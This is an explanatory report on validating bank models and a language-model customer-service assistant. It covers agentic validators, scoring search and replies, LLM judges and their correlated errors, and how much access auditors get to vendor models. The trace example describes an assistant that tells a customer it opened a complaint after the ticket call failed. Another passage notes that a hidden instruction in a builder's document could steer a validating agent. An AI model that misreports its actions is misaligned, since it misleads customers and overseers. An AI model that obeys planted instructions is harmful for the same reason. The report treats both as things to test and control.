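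No agent has yet taken this test. The same person wrote the policies, the faults and the scoring rules, so the results show only that the scoring works on known answers, not how well agents validate models. In the planned pilot, an agent would review 24 submissions, and the pilot would count as a failure if fewer than 20 of its answers were complete. Ahmadi Achachlouei acknowledges that even a successful pilot could not show that an agent saves money.

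### Experiments with agents

Okpala and colleagues, then at the card company Discover, built working agents. One "crew" of agents developed models from public data, and another validated them. In the validation crew, one agent compared the documentation with a modelling guide, one retrained the model, one assessed its conceptual soundness, and one tested it with altered inputs. Two more judged the work and wrote the report. A person assigned the tasks and corrected mistakes.

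The crews shared weaknesses because both relied mainly on the same two language models, and the judge in the validation crew was a copy of the one in the development crew. The agent that retrained the model took its settings from the developers, so it could confirm their result but had little chance of finding a better design. Okpala and colleagues estimated the chance of an unexpected output at 1% to 10% and checked every output by hand. They compared the development crew's models with public solutions and automated software, but, as Ahmadi Achachlouei points out, they did not compare the validation crew with an ordinary automated workflow.

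Some of the paper's results needed more scrutiny. On a card-approval dataset, the model scored about 99.9% on every measure, and the paper treats the model's stability under altered inputs as a sign that it had captured the patterns well. But near-perfect prediction of who will repay is more often a sign of leakage. The prepared data contained each applicant's totals of good and bad debt, which may have revealed the outcome, although they were not among the five most influential inputs.

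For the credit-risk data, the paper gives 1 as the code for default and reports that 78% of loans have that code. But the model caught only 72.4% of defaults. If 78% of the loans had defaulted, the model would have been wrong about more than 21% of all loans and could not have been 93.4% accurate. One of the two statements about the codes must have them reversed, a mistake that a validator can find with simple arithmetic.

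These agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are far weaker than current models. The best recent evidence comes from scientific research. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a system that carries out research projects, along with "audit agents" that search its records. They took 50 claims from one project and altered 25 to make them false. With the full records, the audit agent identified the false claims with an F1 score of 0.965. (F1 combines the share of false claims that were flagged with the share of flagged claims that were false, and 1 is perfect.) Without the records, the score fell to 0.268. The same language model did worse with records from two other systems, where the evidence was harder to find. For one of those systems, every audit missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data both to choose the model and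 to evaluate it.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, and the four with only the paper and code found an average of 0.25. Of the 33 problems the first group reported, 14 matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the other group.

The difference is large, but the groups were tiny and the people who built the tool ran the test. The second group also had no automated checks, so the experiment doesn't show how much the agent added beyond what ordinary software would have found. The planted errors contradicted the code or the records, and an agent that is good at finding contradictions may still not notice when an analysis was never done, as with the missing figures on districts.

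Other work suggests that agents are better at some checks than others. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 survey, describes automated checkers that found nearly all planted failures in running code when they had the logs, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. It also cites a panel of nine language-model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. In an example from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI reviewer read a paper's code and found that test data had leaked into training. A human expert confirmed the leak and found another problem the AI had missed, which was that the code also used test results to choose the model.

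Commercial reports rarely isolate the agent's contribution. *Applying Agentic AI to Model Validation*, by the consultancy d-fine, describes promising results at the asset manager Ampega but attributes them to a combination of agents, AI-supported analysis and easier access to data.

A validator's agent also needs its own controls. It reads documents the builder wrote, and a hidden instruction in one of them could steer its conclusions. Ahmadi Achachlouei would treat their contents as evidence and never as instructions, and would not let an agent skip a test, rate a finding or approve a model. The OCC's November framework lists risk management among the uses of AI that examiners may review, so they may ask about such an agent.

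### Explanations and simpler models

Builders of complex models often add charts meant to explain them. A partial dependence plot shows how the average estimate changes as one input changes. Shapley explanations (SHAP) assign each input a share of the difference between one applicant's estimate and the average estimate. Sudjianto and Zhang warn that these methods only approximate the model and may not explain it accurately.

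Partial dependence plots can reassure a validator who ought to be worried. Suppose that $10,000 of extra debt raises the estimated probability of default by four percentage points for tenants but, because of a fault, lowers it by four points for homeowners. If half the applicants are tenants and half are homeowners, the plot for debt is a flat line. The validator would conclude that debt hardly matters and miss the fault. US law also requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for declining them, and reasons based on approximate explanations can mislead those applicants.

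Sudjianto and Zhang, who have developed interpretable models themselves, would rather restrict the model so that it needs no separate explanation. One way is to build the estimate from a constant, a curve for each input and a surface for each pair of inputs:

*f*(*x*) = *g*₀ + Σ *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *g*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

A model with 12 inputs then has 12 curves and at most 66 surfaces, and a validator can look at all of them. The surface for debt and home ownership would show the fault directly. The builder can still use gradient boosting to fit the curves, so the model can be more flexible than an ordinary logistic regression. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) extends the argument to agents and suggests that organisations that validate them well may come to rely less on large models and more on small, interpretable ones.

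An interpretable model saves money only if the lost accuracy is worth less than the reduction in validation costs. At $150 an hour, 170 hours of validation cost $25,500, so a model that halves that time saves the bank $12,750. In the challenger example, the complex model's advantage was worth $24,000 a year, so the bank should keep that model unless the advantage was due to chance. A larger test set can help determine whether it was, but not how the model will treat borrowers who were missing from the training data. An interpretable model doesn't solve that problem either, because its curves for those borrowers could be wrong even though they are easy to read.

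## Testing an application built on a language model

The validator has to test the bank's whole customer-service application: the vendor's language model, the search through the bank's documents, the prompt, the ticket tool, the filters that check replies, the logs and the hand-over to staff. This is because the validator can't inspect the assistant by plotting its every curve, as they could with an interpretable loan-default model.

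### Five areas to validate

Payzun and colleagues, who do not accept benchmark scores as a substitute for validation, divide the work into five areas.

| Area | A question about the assistant |
|---|---|
| Data | Does the search index hold every current document and no outdated ones? |
| Model design | Why this language model, this prompt and this way of searching? |
| Performance | How often is a reply wrong, unsupported or badly escalated? |
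| Use and governance | Who approves a change to the prompt, and which changes require new tests? |
| IT architecture and implementation | What happens at peak load, or when the vendor's service is down? |

The last area, how the application behaves under heavy load, is easy to overlook. Suppose three times the usual number of customers write on payday and the search component times out. If the software sends their questions to the language model without any passages from the bank's documents, the model may quote a plausible fee that the bank has never charged. Testing one question at a time would not reveal this, so the validator has to send several hundred at once to a test copy and check that the assistant apologises or passes customers to staff.

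The position paper draws on practitioners' experience. It doesn't compare banks that cover all five areas with banks that don't, so it cannot show how many failures the approach prevents. The case for testing the whole application is still strong. The assistant quoted a $25 overdraft fee from a superseded schedule, and even a perfect language model working from that schedule would have made the same mistake.

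The tests differ in the evidence they need.

| Test | What the validator needs | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a question | Questions and replies | The fee changes from one run to the next |
| Rewording a question | Questions and replies | "Dispute" works but "this isn't mine" does not |
| Scoring the search | A log of the retrieved passages | The search found last year's fee schedule |
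| Scoring support for the reply | Retrieved passages and replies | The reply invents a condition |
| Checking tool use | The full record of tool calls and responses | The assistant promised a ticket but opened none |
| Swapping components | A test copy with replaceable parts | The filter, not the language model, blocked a reply |

Payzun and colleagues call tests that use the full record "white-box", a term that more often means access to a model's weights. The bank doesn't need the weights for any test in the table, because its own software runs the search and makes the tool calls.

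### Scoring the search and the reply separately

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation. A validator could ask it 400 questions about fees and record, for each one, whether the search found the right passage, whether the retrieved text supports the reply, and whether the reply is correct.

| Right passage found | Retrieved text supports the reply | Replies | Wrong replies |
|---|---|---|---|
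| Yes | Yes | 344 | 4 |
| Yes | No | 16 | 12 |
| No | Yes | 30 | 28 |
| No | No | 10 | 8 |
| Total | | 400 | 52 |

The retrieved text supports 374 replies (93.5%), but 32 of those are wrong, mostly because they repeat an outdated document. Cleaning the index might fix them, but rewriting the prompt would not. Twelve wrong replies did not use the right passage even though it was retrieved, which points to a problem with the prompt or the language model. Four wrong replies were supported by the right passage and may be wrong because they left out a condition, such as a waiver for students.

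People can score 400 replies by hand, but not 40,000. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes automatic scores for applications like this one. The software splits the reply and the retrieved passages into sentences, converts each sentence into an embedding and measures how similar the embeddings are. Each sentence in the reply gets the score of its closest match in the passages. The average shows how well the passages support the whole reply, and the sentence with the lowest score is the most likely to be invented. Comparing the question with the passages in the same way shows whether the search found something relevant.

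Embedding similarity is a weak test of facts, because "The overdraft fee is $25" and "The overdraft fee is $30" probably have very similar embeddings. Sudjianto and colleagues also use a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is better at catching a wrong number. Their completeness score measures how much of the retrieved text reappears in the reply. That suits a summary, but a reply that correctly gives a customer the one fee they asked for would score low if the retrieved text was the whole fee schedule.

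One of their formulas also has a fault. It averages the distances between all pairs of sentences to approximate the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one set of sentences into another. A reply that copies a two-sentence passage word for word should be at distance 0, but if the two sentences are 0.8 apart, the formula gives (0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0)/4, or 0.4. A validator can catch this kind of mistake by testing each score on a few replies whose quality is obvious.

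### Repeated runs and rewording

Suppose two versions of the assistant each answer 90% of questions correctly. One always fails on the same tenth of the questions, while the other fails at random on one run in ten. If the validator asks every question five times, the first version gets 90% of them right every time, but the second gets only 59% (0.9⁵). The digital team can work through a list of the questions that the first version always gets wrong. Random failures are harder to repair and harder to reproduce when a customer complains.

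*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on two benchmarks, running each task five times. One benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. The paper uses only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. If *s* is the share of successful runs, a task's consistency score is (2*s* − 1)². Five successes score 1 and four score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate. With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run still scores 0.2 on average.

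All the models had low consistency, even with the randomness setting at zero where vendors allowed it. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most common violation in the customer-service tasks was a wrong charge or refund, which should matter to a bank. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues used one software set-up per benchmark and acknowledge that another could give different results.

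Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The study measures this by dividing the success rate on reworded tasks by the original rate. That ratio can hide a problem, because if rewording makes 20 successful tasks fail and 20 failed tasks succeed, the success rate doesn't change. The validator should count the tasks whose outcome changes, then compare that number with how many change when the same wording is run again.

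### Reading the trace

A trace is the record of each step the application took. Suppose a customer wants to complain about a fee on a joint account, and the trace shows the following:

1. The search component retrieves the complaints policy.
2. The assistant calls the ticket tool with the account number but no complaint category.
3. The tool returns an error.
4. The assistant tells the customer that it has opened a complaint and that someone will be in touch.

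A reviewer who reads only the conversation would miss a ticket that the assistant promised but never created. Simple software can find such cases by checking the trace, the record of the assistant's tool calls, for a ticket number matching each promise. It can also check that the ticket belongs to the logged-in customer, that the assistant called only permitted tools, and that it did not repeat a failed call endlessly. A trace can reveal a problem even when the outcome is right, such as the assistant reading a customer's entire payment history to answer a question about opening hours.

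An instruction in the prompt does not restrict what the assistant's credentials allow it to do. To test those permissions, the validator can bypass the language model and use the credentials to request another customer's record. If the request succeeds, only the language model's tendency to follow instructions protects that customer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to platforms on which a bank's staff build their own agents. It says that the platform's software should make forbidden actions impossible, and that a policy prohibiting them is not enough.

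### Swapping one component at a time

Once the validator knows that 52 of the 400 replies are wrong, they can rerun the questions with one component changed to look for the source of the errors.

| Version | Wrong replies |
|---|---|
| As built | 52 |
| Right passages supplied by hand | 20 |
| Different language model | 44 |
| Both changes | 10 |

Supplying the right passages removes 32 errors and changing the language model removes 8, so the digital team should start with the index. After the change, the validator has to rerun all 400 questions. If they rerun only the 52 that failed, some will pass by chance even if the change fixed nothing, and nobody will notice any replies it broke.

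The same method works for other components. Replacing the ticket tool with a simulated one that always succeeds helps separate faults in the tool from faults in how the assistant uses it. Turning off the output filter in the test copy and recounting wrongful refusals shows whether the filter caused them. A new language model may do badly because the team wrote the prompt for the old one, so a poor result doesn't prove the new model is worse.

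### Language models as judges

Asking 200 questions in five wordings, five times each, produces 5,000 replies. Many organisations use a language model to score them. This LLM judge usually receives the question, the reply, the retrieved text and a rubric (written scoring criteria), and returns either a pass or fail or a score from 1 to 5. It can assess correctness, completeness, tone and safety, even in replies that no fixed rule could score.

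Validators disagree about whether to rely on a language model as a judge. Sudjianto and colleagues object that a judge may share the misconceptions of the system it assesses, and that a bank cannot explain how the judge reached a score. Their own scores also depend on neural networks, although a person can check the arithmetic that follows. Payzun and colleagues accept judges as structured evaluators but not as a source of truth. They list 19 pitfalls, several of which a validator can test for directly.

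| Pitfall | Effect on the assistant's score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The judge prefers whichever of two replies it reads first | Show both orders |
| Length | A long, vague reply beats a short, correct one | Pad some correct replies and see whether scores rise |
| Authority | An invented reference to a policy raises the score | Verify references with software |
| Politeness | A friendly reply that ignores a complaint passes | Score tone separately |
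| Prompt wording | Small changes to the rubric change the scores | Fix the wording and try variants |
| Family preference | The judge favours replies from its own vendor's models | Compare it with people and with other vendors' judges |

Studies disagree about whether judge models favour answers from their own model family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judge models ranked their own medical answers with how other judges ranked the same answers. Every judge favoured its own, and hiding which model had written an answer removed only about 8% of the bias. But in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), only 8 of 20 models favoured their own output, while 9 marked it down and 3 did neither. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern. Bias is also hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's answers simply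 because they are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. A bank can't predict the size or even the direction of its judge's bias from these studies, so it has to compare the judge's verdicts on its own assistant's replies with people's verdicts.

### From flagged replies to a failure rate

The share of replies that a judge flags is usually not the share that are bad. Let *q* be the share it flags and *p* the true failure rate. The judge's sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of bad replies it catches, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of good replies it clears. The flagged replies consist of the bad ones it catches and the good ones it wrongly flags:

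*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 8% of replies, catches 80% of bad ones and clears 95% of good ones. The true failure rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75, or 4%, half of what the judge reported. With 10,000 replies, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 320 | 80 | 400 |
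| Good replies | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| All | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, along with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge itself. That uncertainty can be large. Suppose the judge scores 2,000 replies, and people label 100 good and 100 bad replies to measure its sensitivity and specificity. The 95% interval for the failure rate then runs from 0% to about 9%, and over 90% of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity.

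If people scored 200 randomly chosen replies without using the judge, finding 8 bad ones would give an interval of about 2% to 8%. The bank would get a more precise answer from the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when human scoring alone is more precise. At a failure rate of 4%, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies has to be right about 97% of the time to beat human scoring, even if it can score unlimited replies. They tested seven judges against users' votes on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to beat human scoring, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

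A judge is more useful for finding failures than for counting them. In the example, staff would find 320 bad replies among the 800 the judge flagged, but only about 32 among 800 chosen at random.

Comparing two versions of the assistant needs extra care because the judge's error rates can differ between them. Suppose both versions fail 4% of the time, but the new version's style leads the judge to clear 97% of its good replies instead of 95%. The judge then flags only 6.1% of the new version's replies. If the validator applies the old specificity, the formula gives a failure rate of 1.4%, although the true rate is still 4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration between models in this way. The error grows as *Se* + *Sp* − 1 approaches zero. An error of one percentage point in specificity shifts the estimated failure rate by about 1.3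 points when this quantity is 0.75, and by almost 4 points when it is 0.25.

### Judges that share the assistant's mistakes

The correction also fails if the judge misses a larger share of the assistant's mistakes than of the mistakes people labelled during calibration. This can happen when the judge and the assistant tend to make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Helm had 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

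After adjusting for accuracy and other factors, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who don't know the answer would also tend to agree.

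Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, with each judge's own answers serving as the answer key for marking other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked as correct any wrong answer that matched their own. They often overrated models from their own company most.

Now suppose the bank's assistant and its judge use the same vendor's models. Calibration on replies from various systems suggests that the judge catches 80% of bad replies, but it catches only 50% of the assistant's bad replies. With a true failure rate of 4%, the judge flags 6.8% of replies, and the formula estimates a failure rate of only 2.4%. The validator can avoid this underestimate by measuring sensitivity on the assistant's own replies, which is also necessary with a different vendor's judge. Giving the judge the current fee schedule should also help, because it can then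 check fees against the schedule instead of relying on its training.

A panel of judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between two judges' errors, so its panel of nine was worth only about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. A validator who sends only disagreements to a human reviewer would miss those 51 items because the judges agreed on them.

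### Calibrating each score against human labels

The correction formula gives a rate for a whole set of replies, so a validator can't use it to decide which individual scores to trust. For that, Sudjianto and colleagues first fit a curve, such as a logistic regression, that converts an automatic score into the probability that a person would approve the reply. They then apply conformal prediction, using a separate set of human-labelled replies to decide how high that probability must be before the software may act on it.

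Suppose the validator wants the result to include the human verdict 90% of the time, and finds from the second set that this requires keeping every verdict with a probability of at least 0.3. A reply with a 0.9 chance of approval passes, because "reject" has a probability of only 0.1 and is dropped. A reply with a 0.6 chance of approval goes to a person, because "reject" has a probability of 0.4 and both verdicts are kept.

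The 90% is an average over all replies, which is a serious weakness when failures are rare. If 4% of replies are bad, software that approves everything agrees with people 96% of the time but catches none of the bad replies. The validator should check the coverage separately for the replies that people rejected. The guarantee also holds only if new replies resemble the labelled ones.

Sudjianto and colleagues use software to group the bank's documents by topic and a language model to write questions from each group. The documents normally answer these questions, so they add others on topics outside the collection. They then break down the scores by each combination of topic and question type. For example, the assistant might generally handle questions about mortgages and questions that need two documents, but fail on mortgage questions that need two documents. Sudjianto and colleagues acknowledge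 that poor topic groups can leave gaps, and that a small or uniform sample of human labels limits the calibration.

### Agents that change after validation

The assistant is already an agent in a small way, because it can open tickets. Suppose the bank also lets it refund fees of up to $50. A validation in March covers only the versions and situations the validator tried then. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that an agent may take a different route through the same task next time, choose different tools, or rely on another agent that has since changed. The vendor may also replace the underlying model, possibly without notice.

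An agent's behaviour can also change without affecting the totals that a bank usually monitors. In March the assistant might refund 5% of the customers who ask, all of them wrongly charged. In June it might still refund 5%, but choose those who mention a lawyer, and the bank would see the difference only in the traces.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) proposes requiring new approval whenever the underlying model, the arrangement of steps or an outside interface changes. With an update every two weeks, the 170 hours a year from the earlier example would allow only six and a half hours per approval.

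Hsu, who formerly headed the OCC, and colleagues propose giving each deployed agent a profile with an expiry date and a list of changes that would cancel it earlier. The profile states how much the agent does on its own, where it works, what it may do and which controls contain it. The bank can assert each of these four claims without testing it, test it itself or have a qualified outsider test it. The profile's overall rating is the lowest of the four claims' ratings, so thorough tests of the controls cannot make up for an untested claim about autonomy.

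Other proposals try to quantify an agent's risk. Narayanan and Nagaraj combine the agent's potential impact, its autonomy and the severity of its tools. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, multiplies together a measure of the agent's uncertainty, a measure that rises when its beliefs change, and the average loss on the worst days. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the standard formula for expected credit losses, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach.

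| Proposal | What it measures | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety | 15 commercial models on two benchmarks |
| Hsu and colleagues | Whether an agent stays within stated limits | Working draft with a plan for trying it out |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Impact, autonomy, tools and changes in reasoning | A simulation of 17 agents |
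| Dixon | Uncertainty, changes of belief and large losses | Share prices from 2021 to 2025 |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Probability, severity and reach of harm | Illustrative numbers |

None of these tests involved an agent working in a bank. Rabanser and colleagues came closest by running real models on simulated customers. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, one agent's failure blocked exactly the six agents that depended on it, but the simulation's rules guarantee that result. Their finding about false alarms is more useful. A common way of setting the threshold for changes in reasoning flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents that had not changed, until Narayanan and Nagaraj matched the threshold to how the monitor takes its samples.

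Dixon observes that a confident agent can be dangerous if it is wrong. But the formula multiplies everything by uncertainty, so it gives any completely certain agent a risk of zero. A bank that used it could rank an overconfident agent as the least risky.

For now, the bank can learn more by testing the controls on its own agent. If staff must approve every refund, Hsu and colleagues would measure how long reviews take and how often staff reject or edit a proposal. They would also insert wrong proposals and block any that staff approve, so that no money moves. If staff approve 20 of 50 wrong refunds, the agent has far more freedom than the bank's policy allows.

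Approval and monitoring work less well for actions that nobody can undo. Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention reduces the risk in such cases. This follows from their assumption that no review can intercept the action. For refunds, the payment system can provide that prevention. If it rejects any refund above $50 and stops after 200 refunds in a day, the assistant cannot pay out more than $10,000 a day, whatever the language model does. The validator can test both limits in an afternoon.

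## What cannot be established without access to the model's internals

The validator can test every part of the assistant that the bank's own software runs, but cannot look inside the vendor's language model, because the bank can only send it text and receive replies. The bank would be in much the same position with a loan-default model bought from a credit bureau, where it would send in an application and get back a probability. A validator without access to the internals can measure how often such a model is wrong, but cannot answer some questions about why it is wrong and may need a long time to answer others.

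### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, a tester chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. White-box access covers the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the values it computes while handling an input) and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documentation and the vendor's own test results, and a vendor can grant it with or without access to the model.

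| Validation question | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail on our cases? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the vendor's figures |
| Did the model or a filter block this reply? | Rarely | If the vendor shows the filter's response | If access includes the filters | Partly, from design documents |
| Does a rare input trigger a failure? | Only if a test contains it | Better search | Best search, but no guarantee | Clues about where to look |
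| Were our test cases in the training data? | Hints | Stronger hints | Stronger hints | Yes, by searching the data |
| Did the vendor define the outcome as we do? | Only a suspicion, from poor calibration | The same | The same | Yes |
| Is this the version we validated? | Statistical evidence | Quicker statistical evidence | Yes, by comparing weights | Only the vendor's record |

Validators with white-box access to a model's weights still need outside-the-box access to information about how it was developed, such as its documentation. For example, a bank that bought a model to predict loan defaults and had all its weights still would not know whether "default" meant 60 or 90 days behind on payments.

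### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. A model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers rely on the ones they expect to matter and miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. Developers who know the tests can change the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Testers also learn little about the causes of the failures they do find.

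Sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views, is one example. An auditor can question the model and collect conversations in which it does or does not adjust its answers to a user's politics. With access to the activations, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model has probably not kept the information and so cannot act on it. This is stronger evidence against sycophancy than a set of conversations that show none, although the auditor may have chosen the wrong kind of classifier.

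Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what minimum access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model. Knowing the data, the procedure or the structure is not enough to predict how the trained model will behave, because the same data or structure can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. They conclude that auditors must at least be able to query the trained model, since that is what people will use. Querying, which they compare to crash-testing a car, reveals few trade secrets, lets the auditor try situations that have not yet arisen, and works in the same way for very different models.

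These positions are compatible. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal the developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, and Casper and colleagues want other access in addition to queries. Under either position, a bank with complete documentation would still need to test the finished model.

Cen and Alur consider full access to the development process often unnecessary, partly because auditors cannot tailor a large-scale procedure to every system. Casper and colleagues, however, worry that black-box audits will become the norm and create false confidence. The bank can find many of the fee assistant's likely faults by querying it, because most of them show up in its replies. For a purchased model that predicts loan defaults, the bank also needs documentation, because a poor choice of label or training data may show up only after a year of losses.

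Black-box audit results match how a system would behave in practice only if customers later get the same model under the same conditions, and the vendor controls both. Cen and Alur therefore overstate what these audits show when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior.

A bank buying a model can treat an audit as a hypothesis test and decide beforehand who has the burden of proof. Suppose the bank accepts a failure rate of at most 2% and tests 300 cases. If it presumes that the model is acceptable unless the evidence against it is significant at the 5% level, it rejects the model only if there are 11 or more failures. If the vendor has to show at the same level that the rate is below 2%, the bank accepts the model only if there is at most one failure. With two to ten failures, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A bank that cannot inspect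 a model has good reason to put that burden on the vendor.

### Access for outside evaluators since 2025

The makers of the most advanced models give some outside evaluators more access than their customers get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They propose three levels:

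- Black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update.
- Grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with significantly greater capabilities.
- White-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capabilities or a release that depends on the results.

Evaluators also need time to adapt their tests and rerun the ones that fail. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave evaluators before a release was between two and three weeks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). At least one evaluator could query a version without safety filters, or one that had not had safety training. Evaluators sometimes have to rely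 on the developer's statements about what they cannot check themselves. For example, OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, source code, training data and internal test results as "currently highly limited" and at the developer's discretion. That began to change in the autumn. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access, and in November the company signed agreements with four assessors for a pilot programme. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes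 the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's commitment.

More access does not automatically produce useful results, as *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) points out in its title. The results may also be irrelevant to a bank. For example, evaluators who study whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack have no reason to test how it answers questions about overdraft fees.

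### Design and training data

Outsiders can notice harm caused by a developer's design choices without being able to explain it. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, Facebook's software for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. Facebook detected the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Anyone who had seen the weights in 2017 could have asked the company to justify them.

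Some problems in training data also cannot be found without access to the data. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and sexual content, including images of child abuse, that others had overlooked in widely used datasets. The researchers could find it only because they had access to the datasets.

A bank can sometimes correct for a design choice it does not know about, but the correction may fail when conditions change. Suppose a credit bureau trained its default model to predict which borrowers fall 60 days behind, while the bank counts a default from 90 days. On 4,000 loans, the model predicts 300 defaults and the bank records 200. The bank can multiply every estimate by two-thirds, a correction that SR 26-2 calls an overlay. The estimates will then look well calibrated as long as two-thirds of the borrowers who fall 60 days behind also reach 90 days. If that share rises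 to 80% in a recession and the number who fall 60 days behind stays at 300, the corrected model still predicts 200 defaults, but there are 240. If the bureau had disclosed its definition, the bank would have known to watch that share.

### Test cases the model has already seen

If a test question was in the training data, a right answer may show only that the model remembers it. Suppose a bank tests a vendor's language model on 1,000 public banking questions, and it answers 85% correctly. If 400 of the questions were in the training data and the model got 97% of those right, it got only 77% of the other 600 right. The bank cannot separate the two groups without searching the vendor's training data.

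A validator can write new questions to test whether a model has already seen the public ones. If the model gets 77% of 300 new questions right, eight percentage points below its score on the public questions, the margin of error is about five points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new questions may be harder. To check this, the validator can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the public questions appeared. If the older model also does eight points worse on the new questions, they are probably harder. If it does equally well on both sets, the newer model has probably seen the public questions.

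A published training cut-off date is only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. Cen and Alur note that a single date can hide the fact that a model is more up to date on some subjects than others. The validator's own questions can also leak if the vendor trains later models on customers' inputs, so the contract should forbid such training.

Memorised text can cause errors when the assistant is in use, as well as inflate test scores. The bank's old fee schedules were on its website for years, and the language model may have learned them. To find out, the validator can put a made-up overdraft fee of $37 in a test copy of the search index and ask the assistant what the fee is. If it answers $25 or $30, it is probably repeating memorised text instead of using the document it retrieved.

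### Changes the vendor does not announce

A validator cannot tell from a model's name whether the model has changed, or even whether it wrote a particular reply, as the rerouting of Fable 5's health questions showed. A vendor might also change a filter, a hidden instruction or the software that runs the model without changing the name.

A validator can ask a fixed set of questions every month and compare the error rates, but this takes many questions. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, the validator needs about 1,050 scored replies before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

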